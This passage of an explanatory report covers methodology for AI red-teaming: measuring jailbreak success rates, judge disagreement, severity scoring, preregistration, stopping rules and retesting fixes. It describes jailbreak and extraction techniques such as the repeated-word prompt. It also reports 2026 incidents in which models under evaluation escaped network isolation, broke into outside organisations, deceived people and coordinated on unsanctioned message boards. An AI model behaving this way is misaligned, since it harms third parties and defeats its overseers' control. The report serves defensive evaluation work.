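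Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define their success rates ambiguously, and that outsiders usually can't fix this later unless the testers kept very detailed logs. A GRT2-style log of every prompt and answer would let a reader calculate the rate per try, per test case or per tester. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt testers who look for "existence proofs", examples showing that a model can do something undesirable, because those testers aren't trying to measure a rate. By this reasoning, a developer can accept a single success as a finding, provided that nobody uses it to claim that one model is safer than another.

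### Who decides that an attack succeeded

A success rate also depends on who or what judges the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

In their example, attackers actually succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on one system, but catches 90% and wrongly counts 30% on the other. The judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, so they recommend reporting its errors separately for each system and attack method.

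False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If an automated judge wrongly counted 1% of failures as successes, it would report about 20 successes on objectives C to L, where the testers had none in 2,000 conversations. That is nearly as many as the 24 real successes on objective A.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much judges disagree. They first reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judging software.

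Researchers attacked Llama 2 and Llama 3 with GCG, using 520 harmful requests on each. One of them labelled all 1,040 answers by hand, and eight commonly used automated judges scored the same answers. By the hand labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of those to Llama 3. The automated judges gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%.

All eight judges rejected 918 answers and accepted ten. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the human labels counted as successes. Which model looked safer even depended on the judge. The HarmBench classifier gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A company could have used either result to choose a model.

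Some of these differences were errors. OpenAI's tool reads the answer without the request and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Others came from different ideas of harm. Asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as a parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model did what the request asked from whether the answer could cause harm. Their own rule depended on the danger, so an answer about weapons or hacking counted if it gave steps, even steps that wouldn't work, while fake news had to be plausible enough to do harm.

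The success rate also depends on the scoring cutoff. When a judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3% from the same ratings.

The experiment was small, with old models, two attacks and one human labeller, whose judgements Wan and colleagues treat as a reference point rather than the truth. It also shows that large differences can persist when the judge changes. The other attack, which modifies the model itself to suppress its refusals, beat GCG by at least 58 percentage points according to every judge. Suspicion is most warranted when rates are low and close together, as they often are for competing commercial models. Wan and colleagues advise researchers to state the definition of harm, the judge's instructions and the cutoff, and to consider checking any comparison with a second judge.

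### How security testers score severity

Readers who accept a success rate still need to know how bad each success would be. Many security teams calculate a finding's severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns the system and released version 4.0 in November 2023.

A CVSS score runs from 0 to 10. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), an analyst starts with the Base metrics, which describe the weakness itself. To rate how hard the attack is, the analyst records whether the attacker can work over the internet or must touch the machine, what access rights the attacker needs, and whether the attack depends on evading defences, on special conditions, or on another person doing something, such as opening a file. The other Base metrics grade the damage to the confidentiality,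 integrity and availability of the attacked system and of any others the attacker can harm through it. Organisations that use the affected software can then adjust the score for known attacks and their own circumstances.

The answers form a code called a vector. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how the designers turned vectors into scores:

1. They sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups of similar severity.
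2. They asked experts to compare the groups and say which was worse.
3. They ranked the groups with Elo, the method that rates chess players from the results of their games. A group gained points when experts judged it worse than another.
4. Five of the 30 or more members of the CVSS working group marked where low, medium, high and critical should begin, and the group averaged their choices.
5. They spread the groups in each band over the scores available there, for instance 9.0 to 10.0 for critical, and made small adjustments so that a change in any answer alters the score.

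A score of 8 therefore reflects how experts rank weaknesses and doesn't mean twice as much damage as a score of 4. FIRST also warns against using Base scores alone to assess risk, because they measure severity, while risk depends on who is attacking and on the system's surroundings.

Trained scorers can disagree about the same weakness. NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, compares the scores that other organisations submit with those of its own analysts, one metric at a time. For one weakness, they agreed on five of eight metrics. The submitter thought the attack was complex, but NIST's analyst found no reason to think so. For another, the submitter recorded high damage to integrity and availability where the analyst saw none.

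Such gaps may be uncommon among experienced organisations. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT VDE as of 11/07/2025* (2025) gives the German security team CERT VDE 93.4 out of 100 for agreement with NIST's scores, just short of the 95 needed for the top grade. These comparisons use the older version 3.1, and agreement with NIST doesn't prove that either side is right. But people who score software vulnerabilities at least have detailed definitions and someone checking their work, while AI red teams have to grade harms on which even judges of the same answer disagree.

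### Scoring an AI weakness

CVSS fits objective A badly. When the assistant writes a fraudulent bank message, nobody has stolen data from the assistant, altered it or shut it down, so an analyst might record no damage to the attacked system. Another analyst might count the victim's bank account as a second system that the attacker harmed. FIRST also places the number of customers affected and any financial losses outside the scope of CVSS, although these are what a developer would most want to know about a fraud tool.

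The organisers of GRT2 built a simpler scale, which they described as "a crude CVSS score for just this event". They could summarise a report's three grades in a short code like a CVSS vector, but none of the grades measures damage. The significance grade depends on whether the model violated its model card, so instructions for making malware and invented laws could both receive the top mark. The panel could use the scale to decide which reports justified changing the documentation, but a developer couldn't use it to decide which weakness to fix first. AI Village acknowledged that a real system would need something more complicated to help readers understand a report's impact.

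CVSS also does little to account for probability. Software attacks can fail by chance too. To exploit a race condition, for example, an attacker must act within a tiny window of time and may need many attempts. Version 4.0 excludes the number of attempts from its attack complexity metric. A separate metric for special conditions covers race conditions but has only two values, none and present. An attack that works half the time can therefore receive the same score as one that works once in 10,000 tries.

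This simplification does limited harm in ordinary software, because an attacker can often automate repeated attempts and a repair removes the weakness for everyone. With a language model, the developer may be able to change only the rate. If retraining cut the success rate on objective A from 12% to 0.1%, the label would stay "high", because the fraudulent message would be just as harmful whenever the assistant wrote it.

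The label also leaves out who is making the attempts. Suppose each success on objective B does twice as much harm as a success on A. If 1,000 people each try each objective once, A produces about 120 successes and B about 30, so A does twice as much harm. If one determined attacker needs only one success on each objective and makes 200 independent tries at each, they will almost certainly succeed on both (99.8% on B), so B does twice as much harm. A developer worried about casual misuse would repair A first, and one worried about a determined criminal would repair B first, even though both developers have the same severity ratings and success rates.

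The finding on objective A lists results for each approach beside its severity. To make the rating usable, the report would also need to give the number of tries a real attacker gets and the consequences of a failed try. If the developer suspended an account after three attempts, an attacker who builds requests up over several turns would still succeed on A about 78% of the time. On B, the chance would fall from near certainty over 200 tries to about 9% for each account. The developer could consider the suspension rule a reasonable defence for B, as long as attackers can't easily open new accounts, but would still have to repair the filter for A.

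## Whether scope and method can be fixed before testing starts

The client of a penetration test approves the targets before the attack begins, and clinical-trial researchers specify the outcomes and analysis before enrolling anyone. Red teamers often can't describe their best attack in advance, because they work it out from the model's answers. In the invented exercise, a list of attacks fixed before the trial conversations would have missed the approach that produced most of the successes on objective A.

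### Fixed objectives and free tactics

A common objection to detailed plans is that they stop testers from finding unexpected dangers. A plan can list only the dangers its writers already suspect, and developers hire red teams largely to find the others. Testers who had to follow the plan would keep using attacks they knew to be weak and ignore a promising one they discovered on the second day, while criminals would be free to pursue it.

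*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, from the newsletter of The AI Research Center, a small institute, accepts that this can happen if a plan dictates every prompt. It recommends fixing the decision that the test will inform, the target, the testers' authority, the safety limits and the standard of evidence, and leaving testers free within those bounds. It also recommends writing the scoring rule before anyone sees results. The article argues for this approach but doesn't report an exercise in which the institute tried it.

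*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters that protect a model from jailbreaks, describes such a test. The researchers gave testers eight harmful requests and asked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight. Testers developed the strategy themselves. For comparison, the researchers first collected answers to the same requests from a model without safeguards. A jailbroken answer counted as a success if a language model, using a scoring guide, gave it at least half the score of the unprotected model's answer.

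Effort was harder to measure. The testers reported their own hours. To count attempts, the researchers included only people whose queries the filter refused more than 5% of the time, since others might have joined the programme for other reasons. The cutoff is sensible, but moving it afterwards would change the count, so it belongs in the plan too.

In the invented exercise, the team could divide its decisions like this:

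| Part of the test | Fixed before the first attack | Left to the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | A to L | Any new objective they think of, which they report as exploratory |
| Effort | 200 conversations on each objective | Which approaches to try, in what order and how often |
| Judging | The rule for success on each objective, and who applies it | Nothing |
| Stopping | After 200 conversations, whatever the result | Nothing, apart from an emergency halt |
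| Limits | Forbidden targets and methods | Everything else |

Letting testers change their methods during testing makes the success rate harder to interpret. If they shift their conversations to whatever works best, the rate rises without any change in the assistant, so it partly reflects how fast the testers learned.

Investigators call a test confirmatory if they fixed the claim, method and judging rule before collecting the data, and exploratory if they used the data to decide what to claim. An attack that a tester finds by accident still works, but the distinction matters when the tester reports its success rate. Suppose a team tries 20 approaches ten times each, and each approach has a true success rate of 12%. There is a 90% chance that at least one approach will succeed three or more times, so the team will probably believe it has found an attack that works at least 30% of the time.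 If the team repeats that attack in 200 fresh conversations, the rate will probably fall to around 12%. The team can publish both figures, but it should label the early one exploratory.

### How instructions shape the findings

The plan should also include the instructions that testers receive. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, a November 2026 study, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with people as attackers and 190 with software, and found 13 ways in which the instructions varied. Michael Feffer, who also led the 2024 review of six exercises, worked on it with researchers mainly from Carnegie Mellon University and Google. Some testers were told only to "make the AI behave badly", while others were given a named danger with a list of subtypes. Time limits ran from half an hour to two weeks.

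The researchers then measured the effect of wording. They took five sets of instructions written for human testers by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broad version named only the category, the middle version named loss of life, and the narrow version also named instructions for making a particular poison.

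An attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions, and the researchers used them on five open models. The attacker, the method of refining attacks and the judge stayed the same throughout. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples of attacks or harms | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Explicit definition of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
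| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% broad, 16.1% middle, 17.3% narrow |

The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal. The effect of detail differed between harms, so no single wording would have found the most harm in every area. For autonomy, narrower instructions lowered the success rate from 19.2% to 15.3%, perhaps because the attacker had fewer ideas to try. For psychological harm, the narrowest instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%.

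These differences affect what a reader can conclude from a report of few harms. On GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with strong safeguards, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broad instructions and 5.3% with the narrow ones. Two honest red teams could therefore publish very different figures for the same model. The judge counted successes of very different severity, so the broad instructions may have produced milder harms, and the lower figure could still be the right one for a reader worried about poisoners. Neither team would have reported psychological harm, since nobody asked them to look for it. The researchers conclude that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that its instructions never named.

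Instructions had a real but moderate effect. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifted them by 1.31. Increases of that size would raise the average success rate from about 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. All the variables in the statistical model together explained only about a tenth of the variation in whether attacks succeeded.

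The experiment also had no human testers, who might respond differently to the same words. The examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, so the researchers can't fully separate the effects of the examples and definitions from those of the sets' other features. One AI judge scored every answer. The main patterns still recurred when the researchers used an unnamed commercial model as the attacker, and again when they used it as the target.

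The researchers want red teams to disclose their instructions or, where publishing the exact text would be dangerous, at least describe them along the 13 dimensions. A red team could also give half its testers broad instructions and half narrow ones. If neither group succeeded, that would be better evidence that the model resists the attack than if all the testers had received the same kind of instructions.

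### Stopping rules and the time to a first success

A stopping rule is a decision made before testing about when to stop. A team without one can bias its results in either direction. Suppose testers attack objective A, where each conversation has a 12% chance of success, and stop as soon as they succeed. They report a success rate of 100% if they succeed on the first try, 50% if they succeed on the second, and so on. Over many such tests, the reported rates would average −*p* ln *p* / (1 − *p*), or 29% when *p* is 12%.

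A developer who wanted a low rate could instead run ten conversations at a time and publish the first round with no successes. Each round would have a 28% chance of producing none, so the developer would have about an 80% chance of getting such a round within five attempts. The plan to hold exactly 200 conversations on each objective prevents both tricks, provided that the log lists only one round.

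When an attacker needs only one success, testers can report how long that success took. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives these times for two unnamed systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For each, expert red teamers looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer requests related to biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes on one system, where a publicly known weakness still worked, and more than seven hours on the other, where they had to develop a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

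The time needed to jailbreak a model differs greatly between kinds of request and between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's red-team lead, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The talk also compares recent models from different companies, some of which took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. A developer who published only the time for biological misuse would be accurate about its best-defended area, but customers might assume that the figure applied to all harmful requests.

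The time to first success also depends on luck. If AISI timed one search on each system, and a tester had the same chance of success in every minute, the times for two equally robust systems would still differ by a factor of 42 or more in about 5% of comparisons. The 42-fold gap between 10 minutes and seven hours is therefore probably real, but repeated searches by different experts would give a much better estimate of its size. The 10-minute figure also excludes the time somebody else had already spent discovering the weakness.

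When a search ends without a success, the tester knows only that the time to success is longer than the time spent. Statisticians call such a result censored. Clinical trials have the same problem with patients who are still alive when the study ends.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, uses a ">" sign in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) to mark searches that found no universal jailbreak. It ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists the cost for those two as more than $14,200.

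That figure is a lower limit set by FAR.AI's spending. If FAR.AI had spent half as much, the limit for the same two models would have been about $7,100. The limit also applies only to attacks that FAR.AI assembled from some 60 published techniques. Readers can conclude that these two models are much harder to break in this way than Grok 4.5, but not that they are equally strong, because nobody knows how much it would have cost to break either one.

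Censored results are easy to average wrongly. Suppose each of the four testers in the invented exercise worked for up to ten hours on objective B. One first succeeded after three hours, another after eight, and the other two did not succeed.

| How the report treats the two testers without a success | Average time to first success |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 5.5 hours |
| Counts them as successes at ten hours | 7.75 hours |
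| Adds up all 31 hours of searching and divides by the two successes | 15.5 hours |

The method in the last row uses the failed searches properly, but it assumes the chance of success stays constant from hour to hour. If all four testers had failed, the team would have no average to report. But on the same assumption, 40 hours without a success would let the team say with 95% confidence that the average time is at least 13 hours.

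This calculation works only if the plan sets the time limit. A tester who gives up after two hours because the attack looks hopeless would probably have needed longer to succeed than one who was still making progress when time ran out, but the calculation treats them the same.

Unfinished runs cause the same problem when a model is the attacker. In December 2026, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the older GPT-6 Astra had broken into AISI's simulated company network in every run it finished. Slower runs are less likely to finish, so the average time of finished runs would make the model look faster than it is.

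### Models that change under test

Even a careful plan becomes hard to follow if the developer changes the model halfway through. Suppose the developer in the invented exercise updated its filter after 100 of the 200 conversations on objective A, with 22 successes before the update and two after it. The overall rate would still be 12%, but the old version would have failed 22% of the time and the new one 2%. The team would have to report two results, each based on half the planned number of conversations.

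Models that don't change cause a different problem, because anyone can run a test first and register it afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the test now and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so that nobody can have tried the test on that model before registering it.

The method is designed for studies in which a language model labels data. A researcher who wants a certain conclusion can reword the prompt or change the settings until the labels support it. This is a form of p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until the result looks significant.

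Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models classified each of 100 peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers presumed that people had written them all. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The later day was correct about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings, and counted a combination as hacked if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

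The researchers registered their plan on 25 March 2026, after trying the tasks on earlier models. Six eligible models came out later. The first, Grok 4.20, released on 31 March, served as the confirmatory test, and the researchers treated the other five as exploratory follow-ups. Seven combinations had produced a false result on the model released just before Grok 4.20, and only one did so again. Across all 20 models, the false result did not recur on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the diaries.

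Chance may explain much of the diary result. If a model chose between the days by tossing a coin, it would pick the later day at least 53 times in 100 in about 31% of runs, and a repeat run would fall short of that about 69% of the time. Much of the protection could therefore come from having to get the result twice, whichever model provides the second one. To check that the method doesn't hide real effects, the researchers also built a true difference into the diary data. The next model detected it about as often as the same model did on a second try.

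An outside red team could adapt this method by registering its objectives, attacks and judging rule and then applying them to a developer's next release, so the developer couldn't choose a favourable version to test. The team would have to define "next release" precisely enough for a stranger to decide whether a new model qualifies, as Thomas and colleagues recommend, and the definition would have to cover new filters as well as new models. The team would also have to wait for the release. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited 14.5 days on average for a model from any of four companies, and a team that wanted one particular company's model would usually wait longer.

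Unlike the companies whose models Thomas and colleagues used, the developer would have a stake in the result. It could train the next model to resist any registered attacks it had seen, so the team would need to deposit them privately with a third party. Old attacks may also miss new weaknesses. In FAR.AI's tests, the expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the later Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A plan that covered only biology would have recorded a large improvement. Registered attacks are useful for checking known weaknesses, but testers would also need time to explore the new model freely.

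### When the tested model leaves the authorised limits

In many cybersecurity evaluations, evaluators ask the model under test to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data, called a flag. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed that models had acted on real outside systems during such tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. After an earlier disclosure of the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

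AISI's *Incident Report* covers a separate exercise with 122 runs. In ten of them, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, including attempts to deceive real people and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The disclosures show several places where written rules of engagement would have required a decision before the test:

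| Entry in the rules | What the evaluators disclosed | What the rules should have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Anthropic gave its models no limits on where to look for the flag | The machines that the model may attack, with all others excluded |
| Internet access | Anthropic told its models that they had none, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left it open | Which connections are open, with confirmation from both organisations |
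| Forbidden activities | AISI opened the internet on purpose and did not tell the agents what was off limits there | A ban on contacting real people or changing real systems |
| Monitoring | AISI had no system built to watch the evaluation as it ran; general security monitoring raised the alarm | Who watches the test, and with what tools |

On the third entry, the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI explains that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with safety training. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly listed the systems in and out of scope would probably have prevented its own incidents.

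*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* also recommends deciding in advance which events stop a test and who can order the halt. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the people on call let the evaluation continue. A written stopping condition might not have changed that decision, but it would have let investigators check whether staff had broken a rule. AISI, by contrast, stopped its evaluation within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, although the out-of-scope activity had begun on 25 July.

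No wording could have authorised the attacks on outside companies, since only those companies could have given permission.

Better paperwork would have solved only part of the problem, because penetration-test rules assume that the tester might go out of scope but the target will not. The tester signs the rules and can lose work or face prosecution for breaking them. A model can read a scope statement in its prompt, but it does not sign an agreement or face these penalties. In these incidents, the model was both the attacker and the object of the test, and it left the scope the evaluators intended.

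The models in Anthropic's three incidents responded differently, though Anthropic warns that the incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its action would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation and continued. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but it had already broken in. The OpenAI models had broken through technical barriers, so a line in a prompt would probably have been a weak safeguard. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the models not acting as their developer intended) as of security.

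Evaluators therefore need limits that hold when the model ignores or misunderstands them. AISI is adding detailed controls on network access, and is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. It will also check that each task can be solved within the rules. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope, but AISI found that agents sometimes went beyond it even when they had correct instructions.

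The evaluators set out to measure hacking skill, but the out-of-scope actions are also test results. AISI's counts imply that such actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These figures are exploratory and are poor predictions of what would happen in another test, because AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and the runs were not independent: one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. A plan could include a section for such events, as a trial report does for side effects, so that evaluators would have to report them even when the model fails to find the flag.

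Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, agreed with OpenAI to examine only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration related to the attack. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The investigators state that the agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but they list both as outside the scope of their work.

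## Whether a red-team finding can be fixed and closed

Security teams record the weaknesses a red team reports in a tracker, which gives each finding an owner, a deadline and a status. The finding stays open while its owner works on a fix. A tester then repeats the attack, and the team closes the finding if the attack fails or returns it to the owner if it still works.

A company can also decide to leave a weakness unfixed, perhaps because the repair would cost more than the likely damage. A manager with authority over the system then marks the finding "risk accepted" and records the reason, ideally with a date for reconsidering the decision. The attack still works, so a report that counts accepted risks as closed findings makes the system look safer than it is.

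### The payment-card rule

Businesses that handle card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Under Requirement 11.4.4 of version 4.0.1, as reproduced on the unofficial site WithPCI, they must correct exploitable weaknesses found in penetration tests, in line with their own assessment of the risk. Testers must then repeat the test to verify the corrections. The NIST guide, by contrast, lets staff sign a statement that they made the repair.

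The organisation sets its own deadlines for fixing findings. Schellman, a firm that assesses compliance with the standard, gives the example of a company whose policy allows six months for low-risk findings. An assessor would check whether the company kept to that policy. A different tester may do the retest, but must have suitable training or experience and be organisationally independent of the system. Under such a rule, an AI developer's safeguards team couldn't retest its own filter.

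According to GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing*, testers in a retest need to look only for the weaknesses they found the first time. If they notice a new one, the company should fix it, but the retest requirement doesn't oblige it to.

For some systems the standard leaves less to the organisation's judgement. In *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, Kandyce Young of the PCI Security Standards Council explains that after an automated scan of internal systems, a company deals with each weakness according to the risk it has assigned, whereas a scan of internet-facing systems is pass or fail. To pass, the company must fix everything with a CVSS score above 3.9. A fixed threshold prevents a company from rating its worst problems as minor, but it needs a scoring system that fits the weaknesses, and CVSS fits most AI weaknesses badly.

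### How many findings companies fix

The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* covers more than 16,500 penetration tests that Cobalt ran at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cobalt sells these tests, so it has an interest in the subject. Its customers fixed 52% of all findings, but the typical organisation fixed 86% of its high-risk ones, which suggests that severity ratings influence what gets repaired.

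Cobalt's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 state of pentesting report* (2026) warns against measuring speed by the average time to fix a finding, because that average covers only fixed findings. A company that fixes ten of its 100 findings in five days each and ignores the rest has an average of five days. Cobalt prefers the half-life, which also counts unresolved findings. The half-life for high-risk findings was 10 days at the best organisations and 249 days at the slowest tenth.

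The same study also surveyed 450 security staff and leaders. Among top executives, 57% said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the people doing the work agreed. If an outsider has only an executive's assurance that the company fixed its findings, they therefore have reason to ask for the retest results.

Testers rated 32% of the findings in AI and language-model tests as high risk, against 12% across all tests. Customers fixed 38% of the high-risk findings from AI tests, the lowest share for any type of test. These figures imply that about one in five findings from these tests is a high-risk weakness that remains open. The Cyentia Institute puts the share fixed the previous year at 21%, but Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) applied that figure to flaws in generative AI apps in general, so the rise to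 38% may partly reflect a change in what Cobalt counted.

The low share could reflect neglect, deliberate acceptance of risk, or the lack of a known fix. A company that builds a product on another firm's model also can't retrain that model. The figures describe Cobalt's customers, and companies that train their own models may do better or worse.

### Weaknesses without a patch

A model weakness is harder to fix than a default password for three reasons. The developer may not know how to fix it. Retraining produces a new model, which may behave differently on requests unrelated to the finding. And a filter that stops one prompt may let through a slightly different one.

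A 2023 attack on ChatGPT illustrates the third difficulty. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* describes how the model, when asked to repeat the word "poem" forever, began to produce other text, including a real email address and phone number. About $200 of queries produced several megabytes of training data. In the strongest version of the attack, more than 5% of the output matched the training data word for word in runs of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).

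In standard tests, ChatGPT had seemed almost never to reveal memorised text. A new prompt made it about 150 times more likely to do so.

The researchers distinguish a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could attack, from an exploit, an attack that uses it. In this case, the exploit was the repeated word. The vulnerabilities were that the model had memorised much of its training data and that unusual prompts could push it out of its trained behaviour. If a developer blocked prompts that repeat a word many times, the original prompt would fail in a retest, but the memorised data would still be in the model.

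Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye* reports that OpenAI started filtering repeated single tokens. Dropbox's engineers then reported a further discovery about this type of attack.

Developers and researchers disagree about how hard it is to fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, quote Google's view that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows the methods and has a stake in their use. Both sides could be right, since a company can quickly train a filter to recognise a family of attacks while the model behind it can still give the dangerous answer.

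### Classes and instances

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* suggests recording an unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific attack as an instance. Software security already makes this distinction with two public lists. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes types of mistake, such as failing to check user input. Each entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifies one flaw in a particular product. A company can close a CVE entry by shipping a patch, but programmers will keep making the type of mistake described in the CWE.

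The Carnegie Mellon group points out that computer security also has weaknesses with no general fix. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors, which guess what a program will do next and can leak secrets by working ahead on those guesses. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks, is insecure but too entrenched to replace. The industry patches known exploits where it can, adds safeguards that make attacks harder, and layers its defences so that security doesn't depend on any single one. The group wants AI developers to do the same and to design products that stay safe when the model fails.

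The comparison with processors is limited because a processor's design doesn't change after its sale, whereas an AI company may replace its model several times a year. Each replacement can be more or less vulnerable to a whole class of attacks. Developers of open models face a harder problem, because people who have downloaded a model can keep the old version and remove its safeguards. The group is more hopeful about design and thinks AI systems, unlike the internet, are not yet locked into insecure foundations.

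The group's scheme also gives developers an excuse to avoid real repairs. A company could file every jailbreak under one permanently open class called "jailbreaks" and never repair any of them. If it made each class a single prompt, it could close dozens a week without making its model safer. A useful class describes how an attack works, so that testers can invent new examples of it. For objective A of the invented exercise, the class might be "harmful requests spread over several messages".

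### Two successes in 200 replays

The original team succeeded in 24 of 200 conversations on objective A. Suppose the developer follows the team's advice by making the filter read whole conversations and adding similar conversations to the refusal training. The testers then replay all 200, and two succeed.

The repair almost certainly worked against these attacks. If the success rate were still 12%, the chance of two or fewer successes would be less than one in 100 million. The new rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 3.6%. An attacker with ten independent tries would have roughly a 10% chance of succeeding at least once if the true rate is 1%, and a 31% chance if it is 3.6%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 replays with no successes, or about 630 with only two.

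The average may again understate the success rate of the most effective approach. If both successes came from the 50 conversations that built the request up over several turns, the rate for that approach is 4%, and ten tries would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one success.

The team was right to replay the failed conversations as well as the successful ones. Suppose the developer had changed nothing and the testers had replayed only the 24 successful conversations. Twenty of them used the approach that works 40% of the time, so about eight would succeed again, and the other four would add almost no successes. The developer could then announce that its repair had cut successes by two-thirds. If possible, the testers should also replay the conversations on the old version to confirm that the attacks still work there.

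A conversation also can't be replayed exactly, because the tester's second message answered the assistant's first reply, and the repaired assistant may give a different one. Testers can resend the same messages, though some will no longer make sense, or they can adapt them, which makes the retest a slightly different test. They should report which they did.

The replays don't show whether new attacks would work. Someone could split the request between two conversations, which the filter doesn't connect, or write in Spanish, since the original test covered only English. Suppose testers who weren't involved in the first exercise try such ideas in 200 conversations and succeed in 14, or 7%. The developer would then have blocked the reported attacks without fixing the weakness.

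The repaired assistant also uses a retrained model, so the old results on the other 11 objectives no longer apply to it. The developer would need to run another 2,200 conversations to update the original table. GuidePoint's narrow retest suits a patch to one server, but retraining a model can change its answer to any request.

### Flaws that several developers share

Many weaknesses aren't confined to one company. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ChatGPT attack, reports extracting training data from open models such as Pythia, semi-open ones such as LLaMA and Falcon, and ChatGPT. Existing techniques worked on the models without safety training, and only ChatGPT needed the repeated-word prompt.

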